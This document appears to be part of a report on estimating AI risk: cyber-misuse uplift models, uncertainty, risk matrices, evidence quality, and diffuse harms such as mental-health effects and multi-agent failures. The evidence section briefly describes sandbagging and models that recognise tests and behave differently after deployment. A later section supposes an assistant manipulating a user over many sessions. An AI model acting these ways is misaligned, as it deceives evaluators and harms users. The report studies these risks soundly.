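3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline, and it comes from past incidents, crime statistics and a specialist's review.
4. Choose indicators, which are measurements of the AI system that bear on the factors. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test tasks.
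5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that performed at a given level on the benchmark. The change is the uplift.
6. Combine the answers by simulation to get a range for the total damage in a year.

Splitting a scenario into factors gives experts narrower questions, which are easier to answer and more likely to match a benchmark, but it can also add error. A specialist asked whether a gang would get into a company's network can draw on everything she knows about how gangs get in. If she has to rate each listed route separately, the estimate leaves out the routes that nobody listed. Several experts may also picture different attacks as they answer, so that their combined estimates don't correspond to any attack that could really happen. Murray and colleagues stop splitting when going further would add more error than it removes.

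They also ran a small check on the baseline review. They altered three of the twelve probabilities in a model, wrote false explanations for them, and sent the model to their expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was one reviewer and one model. Reviewers who see finished numbers may also shift their own estimates towards them when the errors are less obvious.

To estimate the uplift, experts typically judge how likely a criminal group with full access to a model is to complete a given step of the attack, if a particular task is the hardest the model can solve. "Can solve" means succeeding more than nine times in ten. The experts do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and their answers map benchmark performance to risk. An assessor can then use the map for later models, or for models that don't exist yet.

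The experts follow a version of the Delphi method, in which people make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise. For every number, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. This format helps reduce overconfidence, but a single scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

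### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each attack 10 companies a year, that 5% of the attacks succeed, and that each success costs the victim $200,000. That makes 1,000 attacks, 50 successes and $10 million in damage a year. The groups then get access to an AI model. Twenty more groups start attacking companies, each group has time for 15 attacks a year, 8% of the attacks succeed, and the average loss rises to $220,000.

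| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
| Attacks per group per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 times |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | about $31.7 million | about 3.2 times |

The damage more than triples, although no factor rises by more than 60%. A company that accounted only for the higher success rate would expect damage of $16 million, about half the full figure.

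The probability that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the probabilities of completing each step, given success at the step before. If an attack has four steps with probabilities of 50%, 40%, 50% and 50%, it succeeds 5% of the time. AI could raise this to 8% by increasing the first probability from 50% to 80%. It could also do this by increasing all four probabilities by about an eighth, which would be harder to spot because each improvement would look minor when tested separately.

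Small modelling choices also change the result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses almost the same arithmetic to set limits on risk, but it subtracts the baseline from the damage with AI and holds the damage per success fixed. Doing the same here would reduce the added damage from $21.7 million to $18.8 million.

### How uncertainty builds up

Nobody knows any of these factors exactly. Suppose each could plausibly be half or double the best guess. If all four guesses were too low by a factor of two, their product would be too low by a factor of 16. But if the errors are independent, some guesses will probably be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel.

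The usual way to calculate this is to take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Independent spreads then combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, assuming the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on the log scale:

$$\sqrt{4 \times (\ln 2)^2} = 2 \ln 2 = \ln 4$$

Uncertainty of a factor of two in each of the four inputs therefore becomes a factor of four in the total, so the $31.7 million estimate has a plausible range of about $8 million to $127 million.

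The two totals share many of their errors, so the fact that the bottom of that range is below the $10 million baseline doesn't imply that AI could have made no difference. If there were really 200 criminal groups at the start instead of 100, and AI still brought in a fifth more, both totals would double and their ratio would stay the same. Assessors can therefore often trust a comparison more than either total.

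Independence is a strong assumption, though. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more groups will probably try them, so an assessor who underestimates the success rate may also underestimate the number of groups. If all four errors moved together, the range would be about $2 million to $507 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge not modeling the link between the success rate and the number of attackers.

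The Monte Carlo simulation does account for one kind of shared error. In each of many runs, a computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Because all the values in a run come from the same expert, the results show what happens if a consistently pessimistic expert is right.

The simulation also helps because experts tend to give the most likely value as their best guess, while expected damage depends on the average. Suppose the curve fitted to an expert's answers runs from 80 to 240 groups and peaks at 120. The formula Murray and colleagues use for quantities gives an average of (80 + 4 × 120 + 240) / 6, or about 133.

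The risk from rare disasters is harder to estimate. Suppose that 99 in every 100 successful attacks cost $100,000 and the other one costs $10.1 million. The average is still $200,000. But with 50 successes a year, about three years in five would have no large loss, and damage in each of those years would total only $5 million. An expert who had seen several such years could easily put the average at half its real value. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates the risk when losses follow this pattern, and they recommend modelling extreme events separately.

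The worst events may have no precedents from which to estimate their likelihood. In July 2026, the AI governance research organisation GovAI published a report on attacks against the US power grid as part of its *Threat Modeling* series. The report considers a catastrophe that would leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused, so analysts can't estimate a baseline rate from past attacks.

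### What nine models of cyberattacks showed

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. The simplest is an amateur tricking a small firm into paying a false invoice, and the most advanced is a state agency stealing designs from a weapons manufacturer. Others include data theft, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and sabotage of electricity networks.

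The researchers compared the baseline with the best AI performance available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical model that reliably solves every task in the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

AI as of October 2025 increased the estimated total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The invoice fraud scenario had the largest proportional increase, because models can already research a victim and write a convincing personal email. The estimates were significantly higher still with the hypothetical model.

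The increases had several causes. Attacks became more likely to succeed in seven scenarios, though not exactly the same seven. The number of attacks grew most for invoice fraud and for data theft by very small groups. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest cause of the increase in any scenario, partly because attackers who try more often are more likely to get caught. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

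Murray and colleagues also compared small and large targets to see whether AI would let attackers move up to larger ones. For ransomware, they found no clear sign of this. The estimated number of groups attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones barely changed. The results for electricity networks were mixed. More attackers turned to large networks, but successful attacks rose more against small ones.

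The estimates were lower than the baseline in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. They came from AI models simulating experts, and their reasoning was that the tools of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the decrease was arithmetical, because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's.

In the earlier example, if an expert keeps the best guess at 120 groups but narrows the range from 80–240 to 110–130, the average falls from 133 to 120. A similar 10% cut in all four factors would reduce the total by about a third, with no change in any best guess. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

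In almost every scenario, the range of plausible damage widened as the AI became more capable. All four factors contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, so better data on one of them, such as the number of attackers, would still leave the total very uncertain. In the scenario with a human panel, a few very high values pulled the average above the middle half of the range.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and, for now, "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making", but they think the results can still help people set priorities. That seems fair when both sides of a comparison share the same errors, but less so when the difference between them may come from the width of a simulated range.

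The study also covers only the attackers' side. It assumes attackers can get past a provider's safeguards and leaves out new defences because the researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, says companies must also weigh how their models benefit defenders. A model that finds a software flaw for a criminal can also find it for the software's maker. The net increase in damage could therefore be smaller than the study's figures, particularly if companies spend more on security as attacks grow.

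### Human and simulated experts

Human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 specialists and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion.

Larger panels are possible for broader questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts, and 214 completed all three rounds. They rated severity from negligible to catastrophic across ten areas of harm. It would probably be much harder to find 200 people who know enough about both AI and ransomware to answer the narrower questions.

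The nine experts had some trouble judging their own uncertainty. Disagreeing with the rest of the group is a reason to be less sure, so an expert's ranges should be wider where their estimates are further from the group's average. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). Scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

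The experts agreed more closely on probabilities than on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. This may partly be because a probability can't go above 100%, while an estimate of damage in money has no upper limit.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. A human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values. This made it practical to produce thousands of estimates, but most of the study's findings therefore depend on how well the model simulates specialists.

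On the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the two panels, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Such gaps grow when the factors are multiplied. If the estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be less than 3% of the human figure. In the study, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the simulated experts', and could be more than ten times as large.

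The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. This could reflect real agreement, but all five were simulated by one model and may share its mistakes. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI, which makes little sense when that AI can do everything the weaker one can.

Raising all the simulated estimates to correct for this might not make them more accurate, because the nine humans may have been wrong and the bias may differ between tasks. *Scalable Delphi* mentions an earlier study in which an AI's ratings of scenarios tended to be higher than people's.

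Researchers need to compare risk estimates with events to find out which are accurate. Murray and colleagues suggest publishing predictions before experiments and checking forecasts against the attack data that security firms collect. One of their risk models predicts a rise in ransomware attempts that should be large enough for those firms to detect. If a risk model predicts ten times the damage and no increase appears, its makers should review their numbers. This check is still difficult because AI models and criminals' habits change at the same time.

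### Bands of likelihood and severity

Wisakanto and colleagues avoid exact figures because many of the events they assess have never happened. They place an event's likelihood in one of nine bands, most of which span a factor of ten, such as from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. They place its severity in one of six bands, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with rough equivalents for money, jobs and the environment. A table called a risk matrix converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

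This is much quicker than a simulation, and it suits the broad search for hazards that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend. An assessor can say that an event has a 1% to 10% chance of happening without having to justify choosing 3% over 4%.

The disadvantage is that very different amounts of damage can fall in the same band. In the worked example, damage rose from $10 million to $31.7 million. Both figures fall in the lowest severity band, which runs from $10 million to $200 million. If damage on this scale is almost certain every year, both situations get risk level 4 despite the threefold increase.

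Risk level 4 also covers very different scenarios, with expected deaths (likelihood times number of deaths) ranging from about 0.01 to 350. Some scenarios end up in the wrong order. A 1 in 80 chance of 25 deaths (about 0.3 expected deaths) gets level 5, while a 1 in 11,000 chance of 3 million deaths (about 270 expected deaths) gets level 4. Few people would rank the second scenario lower, even though they can reasonably disagree about how to weigh a small chance of a huge disaster.

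Risk matrices also contain value judgements that are easy to overlook. In the three lowest severity bands, one death counts the same as $10 million in damage. The boundaries between bands are judgements too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* first set the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. A pilot test showed that this threshold was too low, because estimates of current damage already exceeded it.

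Finally, a matrix doesn't add scenarios together. Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level they find, so that averaging can't hide a severe risk, but this means ten scenarios at level 4 get the same overall rating as one. Their paper also gives the number of scenarios in each cell, which readers should check before comparing two systems.

Bands are useful for sorting a long list of hazards. But when a decision depends on whether a risk has doubled or tripled, the assessor needs the underlying numbers, even if they are rough.

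### How good is the evidence?

Both approaches need evidence about what an AI system can do and how much that would help someone cause harm. Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks because they are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them on a new model. For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues examined more than 20 benchmarks and used two. They rejected many of the others for using multiple-choice questions or relying on another AI to mark the answers.

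Even the two they kept are a poor match for some of the attacks. Neither tests whether a model can deceive someone by email, yet the largest increase in risk was for invoice fraud, which depends on that ability. The estimate therefore relies on a guess about how skill at technical puzzles relates to skill at deception.

Benchmarks can also become too easy. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, and by October 2025 the best models solved more than half. Once models solve nearly all the tasks, the benchmark is saturated, and evaluators can no longer use it to distinguish between the strongest models. If they estimate risk from its scores, they will give two such models the same estimate even if one could help an attacker much more.

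In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. They can adapt and combine tricks, which a fixed test doesn't allow. A success shows that the behaviour is possible, but a failure may only mean that the experts ran out of time or ideas. Red-teaming also doesn't show how often real users would succeed, since the experts choose their attempts and are usually more skilled.

Uplift studies come closest to measuring what the assessor wants to know. Researchers give the same task to people with and without the AI and compare the results. But good studies need many participants. In the worked example, AI raised the success rate from 5% to 8%. With 100 people in each group, researchers would expect five successes without AI and eight with it, a gap that chance could easily produce. They would need more than 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference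 by the usual statistical standard.

Some experiments are also impossible, since researchers can't recruit a state's best spies to attack a weapons manufacturer. Researchers can use an uplift study to estimate the success rate, but not how many new criminals the AI would attract. Red-teaming and uplift studies test a particular model, so their results go out of date quickly. Reports of real incidents avoid some of these problems, but Murray and colleagues consider them too scarce for reliable statistics.

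All these tests can underestimate a model if testers don't get its best performance, a problem evaluators call weak elicitation. Testers may write poor instructions, allow too little time or leave out tools that an attacker would have. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Murray and colleagues warn that either problem would lower the estimates in all their risk models at once. This is worse than ordinary uncertainty because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Widening the range around each expert's answer wouldn't help much, because the experts would be answering questions about a less capable model than the one attackers have.

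Bengio and colleagues report that models can also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently after deployment.

For these reasons, a test in which a model does something dangerous is usually stronger evidence than one in which it doesn't. An assessor who relies on a failed attempt to elicit dangerous behavior should record how hard the testers tried, which tools the model had and whether there were signs that it had detected the test.

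### Harms that don't fit the method

Murray and colleagues believe their method can work for the four risks that the Code always requires providers to assess, although they have so far tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. The method would need some changes for loss of control, because a world without AI provides no baseline for that risk. Manipulation may be harder than they expect. Defrauding a finance director is a traceable event, but a gradual shift in the opinions of millions of people doesn't consist of separate attempts that succeed or fail.

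They do not claim that the method works for bias, labour market disruption or other diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time. The method requires someone to set off a sequence of events that an assessor can break into steps, and the harm at the end must be measurable. The scam against the widow meets these conditions, even though the criminal used three companies' models. The gradual loss of skill among office workers does not, because it has no attackers, attempts or moment of success for an assessor to enter in the first three rows of the table.

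## Estimating harm spread across many people and uses

Many harms to health pose the same problem as the gradual loss of skill. Someone who becomes seriously depressed while using the assistant may already have been getting worse for years. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls harms like this "standing conditions", meaning that they are always present across a large population, at low severity, with no clear start or finish.

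An assessor can still estimate these harms by studying a population instead of individual events. Epidemiologists do this for air pollution. Death certificates don't list traffic on a particular road as a cause of death, but researchers can compare death rates in places with more and less traffic to estimate how many deaths the traffic adds.

### Counting the extra cases

The calculation needs three inputs:

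- **Exposure:** how many people use the system, and how heavily.
- **Background rate:** how often the outcome would happen to those people without the system.
- **Relative risk:** the rate with the system divided by the rate without it.

From these the assessor gets the attributable cases, meaning the extra cases that the system causes:

$$\text{attributable cases} = \text{people exposed} \times \text{background rate} \times (\text{relative risk} - 1)$$

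Suppose that 0.2% of people are hospitalized for a mental illness each year, and that using the assistant raises this risk by 1% (a relative risk of 1.01). Both numbers are invented. Among 500 million users, 1 million would be hospitalized each year anyway. The assistant would add 1% of that, or 10,000 people a year.

The event-based method fails here because nobody could pick out those 10,000 people from the million others with the same symptoms, many of whom also used the assistant shortly before they fell ill. A doctor who said of every patient that the assistant probably wasn't the cause would be right 99 times in 100, but would miss every case it did cause.

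The figure is also a net one. If the assistant caused 30,000 people to be hospitalized and kept 20,000 others out of hospital by persuading them to see a doctor early, the formula would give 10,000. It would give the same result if the assistant caused 10,000 people to be hospitalized and kept no one out, although the two situations call for different responses.

The background rate is the hardest input to estimate, because it describes what would have happened without the system. The rate from before the assistant existed is not a reliable substitute, since other things have changed, and neither is the rate among non-users if they are older, busier, or less lonely than users. The assessor also has to decide what "without the system" means. If the company withdrew the assistant, most of its users would probably move to a rival's, and the number of hospital stays might hardly change. By that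 comparison, the company could report almost no attributable cases even if all the assistants together caused a great many. An assessment should therefore estimate harm relative to both the absence of this assistant and the absence of all such assistants, or at least say which comparison it used.

### Why a trial would need 78 million people in each group

The obvious way to check the 1% would be a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the assistant and who goes without. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

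$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\; p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here *p* is the background rate and *d* is the difference the trial has to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). The background rate is 0.002, and 1% of that is 0.00002, so

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.002 \times 0.998}{0.00002^2} \approx 78 \text{ million}$$

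The trial would need about 156 million people, half of whom would have to give up the assistant for a year. The number is so large because the formula divides by the square of *d*, which is tiny. With 78 million people in each group, researchers would expect 156,000 hospital stays in one and about 157,600 in the other.

Suppose researchers run a smaller trial and find the same number of cases in both groups. The table shows how large an effect would still be plausible by the usual 95% standard.

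| People in each group | Expected cases in each | Effects still plausible | Extra cases a year at the top of that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | −46% to +86% | 860,000 |
| 100,000 | 200 | −18% to +22% | 220,000 |
| 1 million | 2,000 | −6.0% to +6.4% | 64,000 |
| 10 million | 20,000 | −2% to +2% | 20,000 |
| 78 million | 156,000 | −0.7% to +0.7% | 7,000 |

A company that ran a trial with 100,000 people in each group could truthfully announce that it had found no effect on hospital stays, even though the result would be compatible with 220,000 extra stays a year. At this scale, failing to detect an effect is weak evidence that the product is safe.

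Treating the 10,000 as a finding would be just as wrong, because it came from an assumed relative risk. If the assumed effect were a 1% fall in risk, the same arithmetic would give 10,000 hospital stays prevented by the assistant. The calculation is useful for showing how small an effect would matter, and so how precise a study has to be.

One way to make the problem more manageable is to study the users likely to be most affected. Suppose the whole effect falls on the 5% of users who spend hours a day with the assistant, and raises their risk by 20%. The total is still 10,000 cases, but a trial among heavy users would need only about 200,000 people in each group.

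The other is to measure something everyone has to some degree, such as mood or writing skill, instead of a rare outcome. A trial needs only about 1,600 people in each group to detect a fall of a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores vary). Nobody would notice a change that small in a colleague, but it can affect many people across a workforce. If scores follow a bell curve and employers count anyone more than two standard deviations below the old average as unable to do the job, the share below that line rises from 2.3% to 2.9%, or about 600,000 more people among 100 million office workers. So for loss of skill, the main obstacle is how many years a study would take, not how many people it would need.

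### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

The best-known numbers on diffuse harm from a real assistant come from OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). The company estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of three kinds of trouble. It gave only percentages, but Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million.

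| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show more than one sign, so the rows overlap and the total is somewhere between 1.2 million and about 3 million. People who repeat the figures sometimes mix up the rows. Gomez and colleagues, for example, describe the 0.07% as including suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI reported separately at about twice that rate.

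OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new percentages. At the earlier rates, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This is a guess, because OpenAI had since changed the model and had warned that later measurements might not be comparable.

Even the original counts are less reliable than they appear. OpenAI explains that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and when a condition is rare, the false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose only 0.02% of users are in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of all users, and nearly three-quarters of those flags would be mistakes.

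Even if the counts are exactly right, they don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Any group of 800 million people includes many with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and some will mention it to a chatbot. Distress may also lead people to use a chatbot in the first place. The chatbot may have made some of them worse and helped others. The 0.07% figure is consistent with all of these explanations. To separate them, a researcher needs to know how the same people would have fared without ChatGPT, which can't be learned from a count of users.

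Trends have the same weakness. Gomez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 had a severe potential for "disempowerment", which roughly means undermining the user's judgement. That share rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the models may have got worse, or more people may have started bringing them personal problems.

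OpenAI also reported that its update cut undesirable replies by 65% to 80%. This is evidence about the hazard, since it concerns what the model writes, but not about how many users got better. The clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so whether a reply is undesirable is partly a matter of opinion.

Hospital records cover people who are already known to be ill. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports on a review of records at one large medical centre, which linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. Of those cases, 61% involved people in their first episode of psychosis. The review can't establish cause, because the same patients might have deteriorated without a chatbot, but it suggests that a larger study should follow people in their first episode.

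### Studies that could show cause

Three designs could get closer to an answer.

In a randomised feature test, the company randomly assigns each user one of two versions of the assistant, such as its normal model and one that agrees with users less often. Technology companies run tests like this constantly, and the company behind the assistant is one of the few organisations that could put 78 million people in each group. But the test would measure the effect of the feature, not of the assistant as a whole, because both groups would still be using the assistant. The company also can't see hospital stays without linking its accounts to health records, which many users would reasonably refuse to allow.

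In a staggered rollout, every region eventually gets the new feature, but at different times, ideally in random order. Suppose the company adds long-term memory to the assistant in 200 regions over a year. Researchers could then compare hospital admissions in regions that already have it with admissions in regions still waiting, without looking at anyone's conversations. The design is poorly suited to slow harms, because if a harm takes three years to appear, every region will have the feature long before then. Events that affect whole regions also add noise, so randomising 200 regions of millions of people each is much less informative than randomising the same people individually.

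A cohort study follows people who choose for themselves how much to use the assistant. It can run for years and cover outcomes that it would be unethical to cause on purpose. But heavy users differ from light users to begin with. Suppose some condition doubles the risk of a hospital stay, and 11% of users have it compared with 10% of non-users. Users would then go into hospital about 1% more often even if the assistant had no effect. This bias is as large as the whole effect in the worked example, and a bigger study wouldn't remove it. Cohort studies are therefore good at finding large effects but poor at establishing whether small ones are real.

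Few researchers have compared the effects of using a chatbot with not using one, according to *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026). One of the better-known trials, by Fang and colleagues, randomly assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot, such as text or voice, for four weeks, but had no group that didn't use one. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) report that, in the trial's updated results, the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. They note that the trial did not randomise the amount of use, so the second result doesn't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes.

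A three-week study of sycophantic AI, meaning AI that agrees too readily with its users, found effects on how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. This is closer to a test of a feature of the assistant, although three weeks is short.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish among students at several institutions, shows why a comparison group is needed. Loneliness fell over the semester in both the group with the app and the group without it, presumably because students make friends as term goes on. It fell faster with the app, so the app seems to have helped, but researchers who had followed only its users would have credited it with the whole improvement. A general assistant could have a different effect from an app built for wellbeing, even one in the opposite direction.

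The longest of these studies points the other way. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. People who kept up AI companionship tended to have lower well-being, which the researchers link to spending less time with other people. But only 439 people answered the second survey, and the researchers' statistical correction for this depends on assumptions about the 743 who didn't. Everyone was already a user at the start, so the study can't show how they would have fared if they had never signed up. A study of this size can track well-being scores, but it can't be used to estimate effects on hospital stays, because an outcome that affects 0.2% of people a year would be expected about once among 439 people.

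### Harm that builds up over time

The worked example assumes that the assistant raises the risk by the same 1% every year, but the effect could grow over time. If the increase is 1% in a person's first year of use and grows by one percentage point with each further year, the 500 million users would have 150,000 extra hospital stays over five years. An assessor who ran a perfect one-year trial and multiplied by five would predict 50,000. The effect could also shrink as people get used to the assistant, and a one-year trial wouldn't reveal that either.

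Li and colleagues call risk of this kind "accumulative". They build on work by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who divides existential risks from AI into decisive and accumulative ones. A decisive risk comes from a single overwhelming event, such as an AI system seizing control. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they could once have absorbed. Li and colleagues apply the idea to everyday uses of AI, where the stakes are usually lower.

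In one example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts, and other explanations become harder to consider. A reviewer checking each reply separately would approve them all. Counting small failures wouldn't help much either, because there may be none to count and the order of events matters. For example, a request for personal information is more persuasive after trust has developed than before.

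They take this lesson from research on social media, where every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole stays narrow. One study in adolescents also found that time on social media was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others, and little difference for the rest. An average effect near zero could hide these differences.

Their paper is an argument and contains no new measurements. They present their chain from flattery to disclosure to manipulation as a possibility to test. The practical advice is still sound. A company can use simulated users to test cheaply how its assistant behaves over a long series of sessions with memory switched on. These tests can show whether the assistant grows steadily more certain about something it can't know, but not whether a real person would become more isolated as a result.

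Li and colleagues argue that the evidence required should match a product's purpose, so a tool for one isolated task needs much less than a permanent personal adviser. This is their answer to the possible objection that years of research would delay useful products, but it helps less with the assistant because it serves as both.

### Harm from many systems acting together

This section has so far treated total harm as the sum of the harm to each user. That stops working when people's assistants compete for the same things, such as appointments or restaurant tables. Each assistant can then make sensible choices for its own user while the users as a group do badly.

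Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Worse Together* with AI agents based on five recent models. In each of 77 scenarios, several people wanted things they couldn't all have. The researchers compared a single agent acting for everyone (the coordinator) with a team of agents, one per person, that could exchange messages. They usually ran each scenario 20 times. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models. The first two rows are percentages of the best achievable result, and the third is a success rate.

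| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

A fourth setting involved group meals and bookings in which one person made a particular request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

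The causes differed by setting. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, especially in larger teams. When Paliskara and colleagues increased the team from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In the scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts in 80% of the cases Opus 5 missed. With group meals, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for that agent to have read it.

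These gaps measure the teams' performance against a coordinator's, and in real life there may not be a coordinator. In a clinic without AI, patients ring a receptionist, and the study doesn't show whether the teams would do better or worse than that. The researchers also designed the scenarios to create conflict, so the results don't measure how often such conflicts occur. Changes to the setup can also alter the gaps. When every agent in the clinic got clearer instructions, including a rule against putting urgent patients off, success with Opus 5 rose to 95%, well above the coordinator's 84%. In the other settings, a team leader or a forced pause to read messages helped. Changes like these have to come from whoever owns the shared setting, which will often be the clinic or the booking site, not the company that supplies the model.

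A second experiment shows most clearly why testing one agent at a time isn't enough. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete, and each agent chose where to send its request. The researchers put a number in each agent's instructions, giving all nine agents the same number in some groups and nine different numbers in others. Overall, the two arrangements used the same set of instructions, distributed differently among the groups.

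With a model called Sol, the agents chose option A almost equally often under both arrangements, 160 and 158 times out of 216. An evaluator looking at individual agents would have seen almost no difference. But groups whose agents had different numbers completed 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 5.12 for groups whose agents had the same number. Nine of the groups with different numbers finished all eight jobs, and none of the other groups did. This is probably because agents with identical instructions tend to make the same choice, so they crowd into one place and leave another empty.

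If an assistant with half a billion users recommends the same quiet beach to everyone who asks, each recommendation may be good on its own, but the beach will be crowded. For harms like this, the relative risk for a single user depends on how many other people use the same system, so an assessor can't measure it in a small trial and multiply the result by the number of users.

### Job losses

Bengio and colleagues identify two "systemic" risks, labour market effects and risks to human autonomy, using the term more loosely than the EU's AI Act does. The usual counts of jobs lost to AI depend on what companies say when they announce layoffs, even though jobs seem easier to count than states of mind.

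A company may blame AI for job cuts because that sounds better to investors than admitting that sales are down. Another may cut jobs because of AI but not mention it, for fear of bad publicity. Layoff announcements also leave out people who were never hired. A firm that stops replacing staff who leave can shrink a department by a third without laying anyone off.

Job losses from AI can also be estimated by comparison with what would have happened anyway. Suppose a group of firms adopts AI for customer support, and their support staff falls from 100,000 to 90,000 in two years. They announce 1,000 layoffs because of AI. Over the same period, support staff at similar firms without AI falls from 100,000 to 96,000. The best simple estimate is that AI removed 6,000 jobs, six times the announced figure. If a weaker economy had reduced the comparison firms' staff to 90,000 as well, the estimate would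 be zero, even with the same announcements.

Firms that adopt AI early may have already been planning to cut staff, which would make the estimate of 6,000 jobs too high. If these firms win customers from the other firms, some of the 4,000 jobs lost there are also due to AI, and the estimate is too low. It also leaves out any jobs that AI creates elsewhere. An assessor can investigate each of these errors, but can't do the same with a claim in a press release.

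### Ranking harms by how concentrated they are

Since good estimates of diffuse harm are scarce, some researchers have tried to rank harms using databases of reported AI incidents. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* that exact severity scores are often arbitrary, and that it is safer to only rank harms from least to most severe. They used 816 expert annotations of incidents, each recording the type of harm and the group affected.

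Their method puts nine affected groups in order of severity and then looks at how each type of harm is distributed among them. The score, called AIH, is the area under a curve that plots the groups' ranks against their cumulative share of the annotations. That area works out as

$$\text{AIH} = \frac{\text{average rank} - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\text{number of ranks}}$$

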